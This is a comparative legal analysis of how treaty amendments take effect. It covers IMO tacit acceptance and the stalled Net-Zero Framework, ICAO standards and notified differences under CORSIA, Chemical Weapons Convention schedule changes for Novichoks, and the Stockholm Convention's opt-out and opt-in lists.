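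Supporters replied that the IMO had used tacit acceptance for more than fifty years, that they had drafted the framework for that procedure, and that nobody had questioned it until that Wednesday. They feared that an exception would make later amendments harder. Their complaint that the objection came late seems fair, since the dates in the text depended on the procedure. The fifty years of practice are weaker support than they seem, because most of those amendments were small and uncontroversial. They provide little evidence of whether governments ever agreed that their silence could bind them to a new charge. BIMCO wants tacit acceptance for whatever version of the framework governments eventually adopt, but concedes that this one is "not a small adjustment to MARPOL".

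That makes the advance-consent argument harder to apply to the framework. A state that joined Annex VI could expect stricter limits on engines and fuels, and probably limits on carbon. It had less reason to expect an international fund that would collect money from its shipowners, and it can reasonably be argued that parliaments should be asked about such a fund. But it is doubtful that consent was the main American concern, since the same March paper proposed that the IMO drop the framework altogether and rejected any fund built on carbon charges.

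### The question returns in 2026

The United States raised the acceptance route at least twice more in 2026. In its March paper, the United States called for explicit acceptance of any alternative measure, according to Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework after formal submission* (2026). At the committee's session from 27 April to 1 May, it asked for explicit acceptance of any amendment to Annex VI. ENGINE's *MEPC 84* (2026) reports that Russia backed the request.

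The same session adopted Annex VI amendments without a comparable dispute. They made the North-East Atlantic, from Greenland to Portugal, an emission control area, where ships must meet stricter limits on sulphur and nitrogen oxides. DNV's *IMO MEPC 84* gives 1 September 2027 as the date of entry into force. That is 16 months after the session closed, the shortest time the tacit route allows. The sulphur limit takes effect a year after entry into force.

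These amendments were ready in October 2025, in the same package as the Net-Zero Framework, and the adjournment delayed them too. BIMCO called them "hostage" amendments and correctly expected governments to separate them from the framework. They also impose costs on shipowners, but they extend a familiar kind of rule to a new area and do not create a fund. The United States and Russia may have meant their demand to cover only climate measures. If they meant it literally, it had no effect on these amendments.

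The framework itself made less progress. At the spring session, 59 states reaffirmed it as the sole basis for further work, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson's *What MEPC 84 means for shipping*. Liberia and Panama, which had backed the framework a year earlier, proposed keeping the fuel standard without the charge or the fund. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reports that a working group in early September left the framework largely intact. Another working group in November ended without an agreed text.

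On 30 November the committee took over the day reserved for the adjourned session. This ruled out a vote, because the IMO had circulated the amendments for adoption at that session only. Gao reports that the Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision, arguing that forcing a vote at the expense of unity could complicate putting the rules into practice later. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states supporting the framework.

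The session closed on 4 December with a three-page outline for a new legal text. The outline would let companies invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and would initially drop the two-tier emissions limits. Even this version is not guaranteed to win enough votes, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

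Talks resume in April 2027, including a one-day committee session on 8 April. If governments approve a text that day, the six-month circulation period will end on 8 October, and the adjourned session could resume later that month. Tacit acceptance would then allow entry into force in February 2029, which fits the outline's plan for rules in force in 2029 and a first compliance period starting on 1 January 2030. Explicit acceptance would again make those dates uncertain. The committee chooses between tacit and explicit acceptance at adoption, so the United States can raise the question again then.

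### Silence and the two-thirds majority

Under Article 16, a party's silence can replace ratification only after two thirds of those voting have adopted a text. The North-East Atlantic amendments had that majority and needed nothing further from governments that stayed silent.

It is only partly supported as an explanation of what happened to the framework, because governments never held an adoption vote. The 63 votes of April 2025 would have been enough for adoption, but the 49 votes against adjournment would have fallen short if the same states had divided the same way on adoption. The 59 supporters of spring 2026 would have been enough only if all of them were parties to Annex VI and no more than 29 other parties voted against. A simple majority for delay stopped the framework in 2025, and a decision not to hold the vote stopped it in 2026.

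Adopting the framework might not have brought it into force either, because objections from 36 parties can block it. If the committee had adopted it with the same vote as in April 2025, the 16 opponents would have needed 20 of the 24 abstainers to object with them to reach that number.

Tacit acceptance may also make the adoption vote harder to win. A doubtful government can vote for a text that requires explicit acceptance and then not ratify it, but it has more reason to oppose adoption if it expects the text to take effect by tacit acceptance. In October 2025 the United States called explicit acceptance a "simple way to forestall" the concerns that it and Saudi Arabia had raised about the framework's costs to trade. Explicit acceptance might also have won over some reluctant governments, but no vote tested this. Even then, the framework could now be waiting for ratifications, as the seven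 sets of amendments to the 1960 SOLAS convention did until governments replaced the treaty.

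## The Chicago Convention: aviation standards and notified differences

The Chicago Convention (United Nations, *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, 1948) has used tacit acceptance since it came into force in April 1947. It also set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation. An aviation standard takes effect unless a majority of all member states disapproves, which makes it harder to block than a SOLAS amendment. It is also much easier to avoid, because any state can depart from it by reporting the departure.

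### Adoption by 24 states

Article 37 commits states to seek the "highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their aviation rules and requires ICAO to adopt and amend international standards for that purpose. It lists eleven subjects, including air traffic control, crew licences, maps and accident investigation, and also covers other matters concerning the safety, regularity and efficiency of air navigation. Article 54(l) assigns this task to ICAO's governing Council, which publishes the standards as annexes to the convention. ICAO now manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices in 19 annexes and six related sets of procedures. A new standard or recommended practice typically takes about two years from proposal to adoption.

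Article 90 requires a two-thirds vote of the Council to adopt a standard. The Assembly of all 193 member states elects the Council's 36 members, so 24 states, about one in eight, are enough. Other states may take part without a vote when a question especially affects them. The Council then sends the text to every member state and normally allows three months or more for replies. The standard becomes effective at the end of that period unless a majority of member states, currently 97, has registered disapproval.

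If the other 12 Council members opposed a standard, they would need 85 more states to disapprove it to block it. Unlike SOLAS, the Chicago Convention gives no extra weight to states with large fleets. Amending the convention itself is much harder, because Article 94 requires a two-thirds vote in the Assembly and ratification by at least two thirds of the member states. An amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

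Annex changes also take effect quickly compared with changes to shipping rules. ICAO's *Adoption of the First Edition of Annex 16, Volume IV* (2018), a letter to governments, gives the dates for new standards on carbon offsetting. The Council adopted the standards on 27 June 2018, governments had until 22 October to disapprove, and the standards applied from 1 January 2019, about six months after adoption. The minimum for SOLAS is 18 months. ICAO told governments in the letter that if they did not reply, it would assume they did not disapprove.

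### Disapproving and departing

The annexes contain both standards and recommended practices. Standards are specifications that ICAO considers necessary for safety or regularity and expects governments to follow. Recommended practices are specifications it considers desirable, and governments only have to try to follow them. A government must tell ICAO when its rules differ from a standard, but not when they differ from a recommended practice, according to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)*. The Assembly has urged governments to report differences from recommended practices anyway.

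Article 38 requires a state to notify ICAO of differences if it finds full compliance with a standard impracticable or "deems it necessary" to have different rules. The state decides this for itself and needs no approval. It must notify ICAO immediately or, when the Council amends a standard, within 60 days of the amendment's adoption. ICAO then informs all other states.

Those 60 days can end before the period for disapproval does. In its 2018 letter about an entirely new volume, ICAO asked states to notify it of any differences by 1 December, a month before the standards applied, and of any further differences as they arose.

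ICAO members, unlike SOLAS parties, need separate notices to disapprove of a standard and to depart from it. The 2018 letter enclosed a form for each. A state that registers disapproval but is in the minority must still notify a difference if its rules depart from the standard.

| | Disapproval (Article 90) | Difference (Article 38) | Typical opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Stops the standard for everyone, if a majority disapproves | Covers one state, for the provisions it names | Frees one state from the amendment |
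| Time limit | The date the Council sets | Prompt notice is a duty, but the option does not expire | A fixed deadline |
| A state that misses the date | Can no longer help block the standard | Can still notify, late | Is bound |

This is easier for the small ministry that Adede worried about. If it overlooks a new standard, it can still notify a difference when it discovers the problem. The disadvantage is that other states never get a final list of who follows the standard, which they would have the day after the deadline under an ordinary opt-out clause.

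### How far a standard binds

When Panama signed the convention, it said that the technical annexes were "recommendations only, and not binding obligations". Parts of the treaty support this reading. Article 54(l) labels the standards as annexes only "for convenience", and Article 28 requires states to follow standards for airports and navigation facilities only so far as they find it practicable.

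Other parts of the convention suggest that the standards are binding. Article 12 provides that the rules in force over the high seas "shall be those established under this Convention", and it makes no exception for states that find compliance impracticable. Article 84 lets the Council decide disputes about the annexes as well as the convention, subject to appeal to an international court or tribunal.

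ICAO takes a middle position. In its 2018 letter, it describes standards as having "a conditional binding force", meaning they bind a state except where it has notified a difference. Streck and Kühme (2026), in *Potential Implementation Deficit May Reduce CORSIA-Driven Offset Demand*, describe a "comply or notify differences" model and do not regard the standards as strictly binding. They add that a standard has no direct effect on airlines until a government puts it into national law.

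Panama's reading and ICAO's both leave a state free to depart from standards if it notifies every difference. If a state departs without notifying, it has broken both the standard and the duty to notify on ICAO's reading, but only the duty to notify on Panama's. A standard's legal status doesn't determine its influence. An EU decision, reproduced in EU Monitor's *EU position for the adoption of international standards* (2023), recognises that ICAO standards can decisively influence EU law.

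### What the record shows

*ICAO Amendment Process*, an undated guide, reports that no amendment has ever drawn disapproval from a majority of states. The guide alone is weak evidence for a claim covering several decades, but the claim is plausible. Blocking a standard would require letters from 97 governments within a few months, and any government that objected could notify a difference instead.

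The number of differences on file would be a poor measure of how well states comply. ICAO sorts differences into three categories: A for national rules stricter than the standard, B for rules that reach the same aim by other means, and C for rules that are weaker, incomplete or missing. A government may file many differences because it has strict rules and diligent lawyers, or none because it never checked. Outsiders would also have had trouble counting differences in 2018, when the electronic filing system was on a restricted website of ICAO's safety audit programme, open to member states.

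Unreported departures are a more serious problem, because airlines and foreign authorities will assume that the standard applies. According to a note attached to the 2018 letter, the Assembly and the Council had "repeatedly noted" that the timeliness and currency of notifications were "not entirely satisfactory". The note gives no audit figures, so it is evidence of a persistent problem but not of its size.

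Late compliance is also a problem. A paper submitted to ICAO's 41st Assembly proposed that the Council examine why states around the world had trouble meeting the dates for certain standards. It attributed part of the problem to how ICAO develops standards, and proposed a process that paid more attention to whether states could implement them.

### Certificates and access to airspace

A state may depart from a standard, but Article 33 requires other states to recognise its airworthiness certificates and crew licences only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. Under Article 39, an aircraft that fell short of an airworthiness standard when it was certified must have a full list of its shortcomings with its certificate, as must a pilot who does not fully meet the licensing standard with their licence. Article 40 bars these aircraft and pilots from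 international flights unless the states they enter give permission.

A government that licenses pilots with less training than the standard requires complies with Article 38 if it notifies the difference. These pilots can fly at home, but their licences must list the requirements they do not meet, and any country on an international route can turn them away. An airline with foreign routes would therefore have good reason to train its pilots to the full standard.

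States' control over their airspace adds to this pressure. Article 6 requires a scheduled international service to have permission from every state it flies over or into, and those states can set conditions. Article 16 lets authorities inspect an aircraft's certificates when it lands or departs. Because an airline needs permission before it can start a scheduled service, it is more exposed than a shipowner whose flag state has objected to a SOLAS amendment.

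The convention also has formal penalties. If an airline does not conform to a final decision in a dispute, states must close their airspace to it, and the Assembly must suspend the voting rights of a state in default. These penalties apply only after a dispute and a ruling, so the rules on certificates and access probably do more to keep safety standards uniform from day to day. Those rules work best for standards that affect whether an aircraft or its crew can get a valid certificate, and do much less for a standard on carbon emissions.

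### The carbon offsetting scheme

The standards in the 2018 letter belong to the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA), which the Assembly agreed in 2016. Airlines must buy and cancel carbon credits to offset growth in the sector's emissions above a baseline, which since 2024 has been 85 per cent of 2019 emissions. The amount each airline must offset is its covered emissions multiplied by a growth factor for the whole sector. With a factor of 0.15, an airline with one million tonnes of covered emissions would have to offset 150,000 tonnes.

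Article 37 does not list carbon offsetting among its subjects, and offsetting has a fairly loose connection to the safety, regularity and efficiency of air navigation. An opponent could have argued that it did not belong in a technical annex, as several governments have argued about the shipping charge. Yet CORSIA's standards became effective within four months of adoption, while governments have still not adopted the shipping framework.

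This is probably because CORSIA threatened its opponents less. Airlines have to offset emissions only on flights between participating states, and participation was voluntary until the end of 2026. A government that disliked the scheme could stay out without having to block it, and one that joined could still notify differences.

China, India and Russia stayed out of the voluntary phases. They also made reservations to the Assembly's 2019 resolution on climate change, according to ICAO's *Summary Listing of Reservations to Resolutions A40-18 and A40-19*. A reservation records disagreement with a resolution, but it does not replace notifying ICAO under Article 38 that a state's practice differs from a standard.

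The EU supports the scheme but has notified differences from it. It agreed its first list on 29 November 2018, just before ICAO's deadline. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025) contains an updated list. Most of the differences it describes are stricter EU rules. For instance, airlines must report their emissions by 31 March instead of 30 April and have fewer ways to measure their fuel use. A few are looser, such as an exemption from monitoring for scientific research flights, which the Commission put in Category C.

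The largest difference is that the EU does not require offsets for flights within the European Economic Area or between it and Switzerland or the UK. Regional emissions trading systems cover these flights instead. The European Commission argues that these systems are stricter. It estimates that CORSIA would have required offsets of 5 million tonnes on these routes for 2024, whereas EU emissions trading addressed more than half of the 49.1 million tonnes from flights within the area in 2022.

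The Commission proposed this update in March 2025, almost 15 months after the second edition of the standards became applicable. Under an opt-out clause with a deadline, the EU would have been too late to exempt itself from anything new in that edition.

By 2026, 130 states were taking part in CORSIA, but Streck and Kühme found that only a few had passed laws with binding offsetting obligations and penalties. EU law sets a penalty of €100 per tonne, and Japan can withdraw an airline's business licence. The United Arab Emirates has ruled out fines and relies on airlines' concern for their reputations. The United States had the highest offsetting requirements in the first phase but has no federal law to enforce them. Under ICAO's categories, a state with no national rule on a standard has a Category C difference and should notify it.

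By contrast, governments support the scheme at ICAO. ICAO's *Global harmonization through CORSIA remains essential* (2026) describes the backing at the most recent Assembly as unanimous. A government gives up little by voting for CORSIA if it never makes its airlines buy credits.

Airlines have until January 2028 to cancel credits for 2024 to 2026, so the main test of compliance is still to come. The airline association IATA estimates that they will need credits for 169.5 to 214.8 million tonnes, according to ATC News' *CORSIA* (2026). Participation becomes mandatory for most ICAO members from 2027. IATA expects the scheme to cover about 85 per cent of emissions from then on, according to Orient Aviation's *IATA marks the 10th anniversary of CORSIA* (2026).

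"Mandatory" has a limited meaning here, because Article 38 still applies. China or India could notify a difference or simply not legislate. Streck and Kühme cite an estimate that the scheme would be about 15 per cent less effective without China and about 5 per cent less without India.

The European Commission has already concluded that CORSIA falls short of the EU's criteria, GreenAir News reports, which include alignment with the Paris Agreement and coverage of more than 70 per cent of international aviation emissions. On 17 July 2026 the Commission proposed extending EU emissions trading from 2029 to flights leaving for destinations within 5,000 km of Frankfurt. This would cover routes to Istanbul and Dubai but not to the United States or China, as Lecca (2026) explains in *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East*.

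ICAO objected that the plan would undermine and duplicate CORSIA. The EU would still apply CORSIA until 2035, with a deduction to avoid charging airlines twice, according to Linklaters' *EU ETS Commission publishes proposal for the revised Emissions Trading System*. The Council of the EU and the European Parliament have not yet agreed to the proposal.

Notifying the plan as a stricter rule would meet the EU's duty under Article 38, but would not settle whether other states must accept a charge on their airlines. The EU has a practical advantage in that dispute because those airlines need access to its airports.

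## The Chemical Weapons Convention: changing the lists of chemicals

An approved change to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals binds all 193 parties. They cannot opt out by notifying a difference, as states can with aviation standards. The convention, in force since April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its lists, called schedules, name chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. A change can pass without a vote of the full membership if no party objects, but a single objection forces a vote.

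### Two amendment rules in one article

The ordinary amendment rule is hard to satisfy. Under Article XV of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an amendment goes to a special conference if a third of the parties support considering it. It then needs yes votes from a majority of all parties, with no votes against. Every state that voted yes must also ratify it. The amendment binds all parties, including those that abstained, thirty days after the last of these ratifications.

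With 193 parties, an amendment needs at least 97 yes votes, and every state that votes yes must then ratify it. One state can stop the amendment by voting no, or by voting yes and never ratifying. Each yes vote beyond 97 only adds another required ratification.

Paragraphs 4 and 5 of the same article set out a simplified procedure for changing the annexes. All changes to the Annex on Chemicals, which contains the lists, must follow this procedure. Changes to the other annexes can follow it only if they concern matters "of an administrative or technical nature". A few provisions cannot be changed this way, including the part on challenge inspections, which one party can demand on another's territory.

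The treaty does not define "administrative or technical". The Executive Council, which has 41 members, considers whether a proposal qualifies. If any party disputes the Council's recommendation, the Conference of the States Parties, where every party has a vote, decides. In practice, these two bodies determine what the phrase covers, and the Council interpreted it broadly in 2004.

### How the simplified procedure works

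Any party can send a proposal to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff and has 60 days to evaluate its consequences. The Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend adoption or rejection. Either recommendation needs the votes of two thirds of all Council members, or 28 votes. The parties then have 90 days to object. If none does, the proposal is approved or rejected as the Council recommended. A draft AI treaty has since borrowed this 90-day objection rule.

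If even one party objects, the proposal goes to the next session of the Conference, which must first try to reach consensus. If there is still no consensus after 24 hours, the Conference can decide by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. An approved change enters into force for all parties 180 days after the Director-General notifies them of the approval, unless the Council or the Conference sets a different period.

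The process takes about 360 days if every body uses its full time and no party objects. The change then needs neither ratification nor the adoption vote that SOLAS requires. A change recommended by 28 Council members binds the other 165 parties if none of them objects.

An objection here only moves the decision to the Conference. It does not block the change or let the objecting state opt out, and a state that loses at the Conference must comply or leave the treaty. In Bélanger and Morin's terms for environmental agreements, the ordinary rule is a Hard Veto and the simplified procedure is close to a Hard Majority.

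### The two earlier changes

The parties had used the simplified procedure twice before they changed the lists. The first change concerned saxitoxin, a toxin on the strictest list. According to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade's *Change to Section B of Part VI*, it added a rule on transfers of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes. The rule took effect on 31 October 1999. Finland timed its new law for the same day, but OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000) reports that a number of other parties were still amending theirs the following January.

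The second change was for Libya, which wanted to turn a former chemical weapons plant at Rabta into a factory for drugs against AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis. The convention allowed such conversions only until 2003, and Libya had joined too late. The proposed change gave late joiners their own deadline.

Letting a government keep a former weapons plant is more than a clerical matter. Scoop's *EC-37 Discussions of Technical Change to Permit Conversion*, an American diplomatic cable from July 2004, reports that several delegations liked the idea of a technical change to allow this but wanted their capitals to check the legal basis. Germany suggested that the Council could resolve the problem through interpretation. France accepted that a technical change was the right route but wanted a single new deadline, in 2009, instead of case-by-case decisions.

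The Council recommended the change unanimously in October 2004. Germany then warned that it might have to object because its parliament might not manage to consider the change within 90 days over the Christmas holidays. Javits, the US ambassador to the OPCW, called this "unhelpful" in a cable, *Approval of Technical Change to Allow Conversion of Rabta Facility*. In November, the Conference approved the conversion on condition that the change took effect (OPCW, *Request by the Libyan Arab Jamahiriya*, 2004).

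The change probably passed without any state objecting. The UN gave notice of it on 29 July 2005, whereas an objection would normally have delayed it until the next annual Conference, late that year. Still, the German warning shows that short deadlines can trouble large ministries as well as small ones. Germany had plenty of lawyers, but its parliament wanted a say, and 90 days left little time for that.

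The later change was the first to the lists, but these two cases show that it was not the first to the treaty. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) is therefore wrong to call it "the first ever modification to the treaty". In November 2019, China Daily quoted the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, making the narrower claim that it was a first for the Annex on Chemicals.

### What the ban covers and what the lists are for

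The ban covers chemicals whether or not they are on the lists, known as schedules, which carry a notice that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Under Article II, any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this test the general-purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

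A poison can therefore be an illegal weapon without appearing on any list. A state that joins the treaty must also declare any chemical weapons it holds, even if the chemicals in them are not listed.

The lists affect activities that the treaty permits. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no peaceful use, Schedule 2 for those that pose a significant risk but are not made in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 for those that industry may make in bulk. The treaty gives criteria for each schedule, and those for Schedule 1 include past use as a weapon, close chemical similarity to a chemical already listed, and a lack of peaceful uses. Because governments only have to take these criteria into account, they can disagree about whether a chemical belongs on a list.

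For a Schedule 1 chemical, a government has to declare the facilities that make it, report on them every year, give notice of transfers and admit inspectors. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of such chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes are exempt.

Suppose a defence laboratory makes a kilogram of an unlisted nerve agent and says it is for testing gas masks. The work is legal if that is true, but otherwise the laboratory is making a weapon and its government is violating the treaty. The declaration rules for listed chemicals do not apply to this agent, so inspectors have no declaration to check and may never find out whether the laboratory's claim is true. An outdated list therefore weakens verification, although weapons made from unlisted chemicals remain illegal.

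### The Novichok case

Novichok is an informal name for several families of nerve agents. Former Soviet scientists say the Soviet Union developed them during the Cold War, while Russia denies having researched or produced them. On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with one of these agents in Salisbury, England. On 30 June a discarded perfume bottle exposed two people in nearby Amesbury to the same agent, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. The UK blamed Russia, which rejected the accusation.

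OPCW laboratories confirmed the identity of the chemical, which was not on any of the lists. In April 2018 Guatemala asked whether the incident might lead to the use of Article XV, and Russia itself recommended that the Director-General draft changes to the lists. Kelle (2022), who worked at the OPCW at the time, writes in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the states making such calls did not fully appreciate that a party had to submit a formal proposal. No party submitted one for another six months.

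Most of the dates below come from the two Conference decisions in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023).

| Date | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | 0 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose listing two families of Novichoks |
| 29 November 2018 | 44 | Russia submits a rival proposal in five parts |
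| 14 December 2018 | 59 | The Director-General issues an evaluation of the joint proposal |
| 14 January 2019 | 90 | The Council recommends the joint proposal |
| 25 February 2019 | 132 | The Council turns down the Russian proposal |
| 9 April 2019 | 175 | Russia objects to the joint proposal, and Burundi objects to the rejection of the Russian one |
| 24 September 2019 | 343 | Russia submits a modified proposal without the fifth part |
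| 27 November 2019 | 407 | The Conference adopts both proposals by consensus |
| 10 December 2019 | 420 | The Director-General notifies all parties |
| 7 June 2020 | 600 | The changes enter into force |

The Director-General and the Council met their deadlines for the joint proposal, with a combined one day to spare. The Council acted by consensus, though Russia disassociated itself from the consensus without opposing the decision. In 2004 Javits had taken a Council consensus as a reason to expect no objections from the parties. But in 2019 Russia objected 85 days after the Council's decision, shortly before the objection period ended.

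By far the longest wait was the 232 days between the objection and the decision, because the Conference meets once a year. A special session, which a third of the parties can call, might have decided the matter sooner. Without the objection, the listing would have taken effect around October 2019, about eight months earlier than it did. Even so, the process took 600 days, less than the roughly 24 months an undisputed SOLAS amendment normally needs.

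### What the objection achieved

Russia alone could not have stopped the joint proposal, because the Conference could have adopted it by a two-thirds majority of those voting. But the delay gave Russia time to save most of its own proposal.

The first two parts of that proposal covered only some of the Novichoks in the joint proposal. The third covered one more Novichok. The fourth covered carbamates, which are chemically unrelated to Novichoks but attack the same enzyme in the nervous system. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, the United States researched carbamates as possible weapons during the Cold War but never weaponized them. The fifth covered a group of chemicals that some published sources describe as Novichoks. The OPCW's staff concluded that this group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.

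Kelle reports that the Council voted to reject the package, largely because of that fifth part. Costanzi and Koblentz quote a summary that attributes the outcome to a failure to reach consensus on the same part. The Conference's later decision refers only to "the outcome of this meeting", without specifying what the Council had decided. Burundi's objection ensured that the package went to the Conference, whatever the Council had formally done. If a recommendation to reject the package had stood for 90 days without an objection, Russia would have had to start again.

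Russia then offered to merge the two proposals, but the sponsors of the joint proposal insisted on separate decisions. In September Russia dropped the fifth part of its proposal, and in November the Conference adopted both proposals with one stroke of the gavel, without needing to use its power to vote.

Costanzi and Koblentz call this "a victory for diplomacy", and Kelle calls it a "temporary island of cooperation" at a time of bitter disputes over Syria's use of chemical weapons. The voting rule probably helped. Russia knew it might lose a vote on the joint proposal and needed other states' support for its own, so it had good reason to settle. It is impossible to tell whether the sponsors would have accepted the carbamates without the objection. The compromise made the list longer without weakening the original proposal.

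### From entry into force to inspection

OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives 7 June 2020 as the date the changes entered into force for all parties, as Article XV requires. But the Canada Treaty Series lists them as in force for Canada only on 5 February 2021, without explaining the difference, although Canada had co-sponsored one of them. Governments generally had to take domestic steps before they could apply the new list, and OPCW staff told them to review their laws and decide how to implement it under their own constitutional procedures.

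The convention also has no specific rules for declaring newly listed chemicals, so OPCW staff had to work out deadlines from the existing rules. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) covers four situations, depending on whether a facility was already declared and whether it was already working with the new chemicals. The hardest was an undeclared facility where such work was under way on 7 June 2020, because the convention sets no deadline for that case. If the work was to continue into 2021, the guidance set a deadline of 2 October 2020, almost two years after the joint proposal.

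Facilities that no longer existed by June 2020 were exempt from declaration. Costanzi and Koblentz point to the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks originated. In April 2018, a month after the UK's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the site. It said the reason was that it had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons. If it finished the demolition in time, it had nothing to declare there under the new entries.

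In August 2020, about ten weeks after the new list took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Tests on samples that the OPCW collected in Germany found another nerve agent that was not on any list. Kelle says its structure combined features of several chemicals added in June, and takes the case as evidence of the limits of using lists to apply a general ban.

The new entries make this harder. Two of them cover whole families of Novichoks, so changing a molecule slightly will often leave it on the list. The entry for the extra Novichok from Russia's proposal covers only one compound. Costanzi and Koblentz had recommended in April 2020 that the parties extend this entry to the compound's whole family, and add another Novichok family and more carbamates. Even with broader entries, a chemist who knows the list can still look for a compound just outside it, though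 using that compound as a weapon would be illegal whether or not it was listed.

### Twenty-three years without a change

The lists stayed the same from April 1997 to June 2020, even though some governments knew of chemicals to add.

The political explanation is that states preferred to keep quiet about the Novichok agents. Costanzi and Koblentz write that Western governments knew about the programme by the 1990s but left the agents out of the treaty negotiations because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new class of weapon to others who might want it. The same fears would have applied to any later proposal, because listing a chemical means publishing its structure. Russia, which denied having made the agents, was unlikely to propose listing them either. When the proposals came, each side included chemicals associated with the other's Cold War research, which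 also supports the political explanation.

Kelle's account supports a more technical explanation, that Novichoks were hard to list because nobody could establish what they were. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board looked at the reports about them in 2011 and found nothing that could confirm them. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, had published structures in a book, but other publications gave different ones, and many of the molecules had no supporting experimental data.

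The two explanations are fairly compatible, because some governments probably had part of the missing information and did not want to share it. The Salisbury attack removed both obstacles by giving OPCW laboratories samples to analyse and making secrecy much less useful.

The amendment procedure looks like a minor cause of the delay. It worked in 1999 and 2005, and again in 2019 despite an objection from a major power. Its main weakness here was that only a party can submit a proposal. The OPCW's staff cannot, and the advisory board can only recommend that governments consider a change. More than 21 years passed between the treaty's entry into force and the joint proposal, and a faster procedure could have shortened only the 600 days that followed.

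## The Stockholm Convention: opt-out and opt-in side by side

The Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants also works through lists of chemicals, but each state can choose, when it joins, whether its silence about a new entry counts as acceptance. For most parties it does, but eighteen have chosen to be bound by a new entry only if they ratify it. Both groups receive the same amendments on the same day, so the treaty allows an unusually direct comparison of opt-out and opt-in.

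Persistent organic pollutants are toxic chemicals that break down slowly, build up in animals and travel long distances, so no country can protect itself by acting alone. The Stockholm Convention took effect in 2004, covering twelve of them. Parties must eliminate the chemicals in Annex A, restrict those in Annex B (originally only DDT) and reduce releases of the by-products in Annex C, such as dioxins. The treaty has 186 parties, including the EU. The United States signed but never ratified it.

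### From nomination to listing

The Australian Government's *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs)* (2003), an analysis written for parliament before Australia joined, describes three stages for adding a chemical. Any party can nominate a chemical. A scientific review committee then assesses whether it persists, accumulates, travels and does harm. The Conference of the Parties then decides whether to add it, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a three-quarters majority.

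The scientific stage can take years. In 2025 the Conference listed medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals. Its decision, reprinted in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (2026), cites committee documents from three successive meetings. The Conference also listed the pesticide chlorpyrifos and a group of long-chain fluorinated acids that year.

A listing can also include exemptions for particular uses. Australia planned to claim one for mirex, a pesticide on the original list, because nothing else worked against the giant termites of its tropical north. A party can therefore accept a listing and still keep a use it cares about, so it should have less need to refuse.

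### A year to refuse, or no deadline to accept

Under Article 22, the UN, as the treaty's depositary, notifies all parties of an adopted listing. A party that can't accept it has one year from that notice to say so in writing. When the year ends, the listing takes effect for every party that has not refused. According to the International Environmental Agreements Database, a party may withdraw its refusal at any time, and the listing then applies to it too. A refusal exempts only the party that makes it, so however many parties refuse, the listing still takes effect for the rest.

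The opt-out period starts when the UN sends notice of an amendment, which can be long after the vote. The 2015 Conference closed on 15 May, according to the UK Government's *Amendments to the Annexes of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024), but the UN sent its notice on 15 December. As a result, the new listings did not bind any party until 19 months after the Conference.

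Article 25(4) lets a state reverse the default by declaring, when it joins, that amendments to Annexes A, B and C will bind it only once it ratifies them. Such a party can stay silent indefinitely without being bound. An amendment takes effect for it 90 days after it deposits its acceptance.

The declaration belongs in the instrument of ratification, so a state that joins without one can't easily add it later. The timing seems slightly flexible, since the United Nations' *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* dates India's declaration ten weeks after its ratification, but before the treaty took effect for India. Withdrawing a declaration is simple, and Slovakia, Spain and Estonia all did so after starting as opt-in parties.

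### What each group has accepted

The UN's status record, *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, lists 168 parties under the opt-out rule and 18 under opt-in. The opt-in parties are Argentina, Australia, Bahrain, Bangladesh, Botswana, Canada, China, Guatemala, India, Mauritius, Micronesia, Moldova, Russia, Slovenia, South Korea, Uzbekistan, Vanuatu and Venezuela. The Conference has amended the lists in nine rounds, most covering several chemicals.

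| Round adopted | Takes effect by silence | Opt-out parties that refused at least part | Opt-in parties that accepted at least part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | August 2010 | 1 | 13 |
| 2011 | October 2012 | 0 | 11 |
| 2013 | November 2014 | 3 | 9 |
| 2015 | December 2016 | 0 | 8 |
| 2017 | December 2018 | 0 | 7 |
| 2019 | December 2020 | 1 | 5 |
| 2022 | November 2023 | 1 | 2 |
| 2023 | February 2025 | 6 | 1 |
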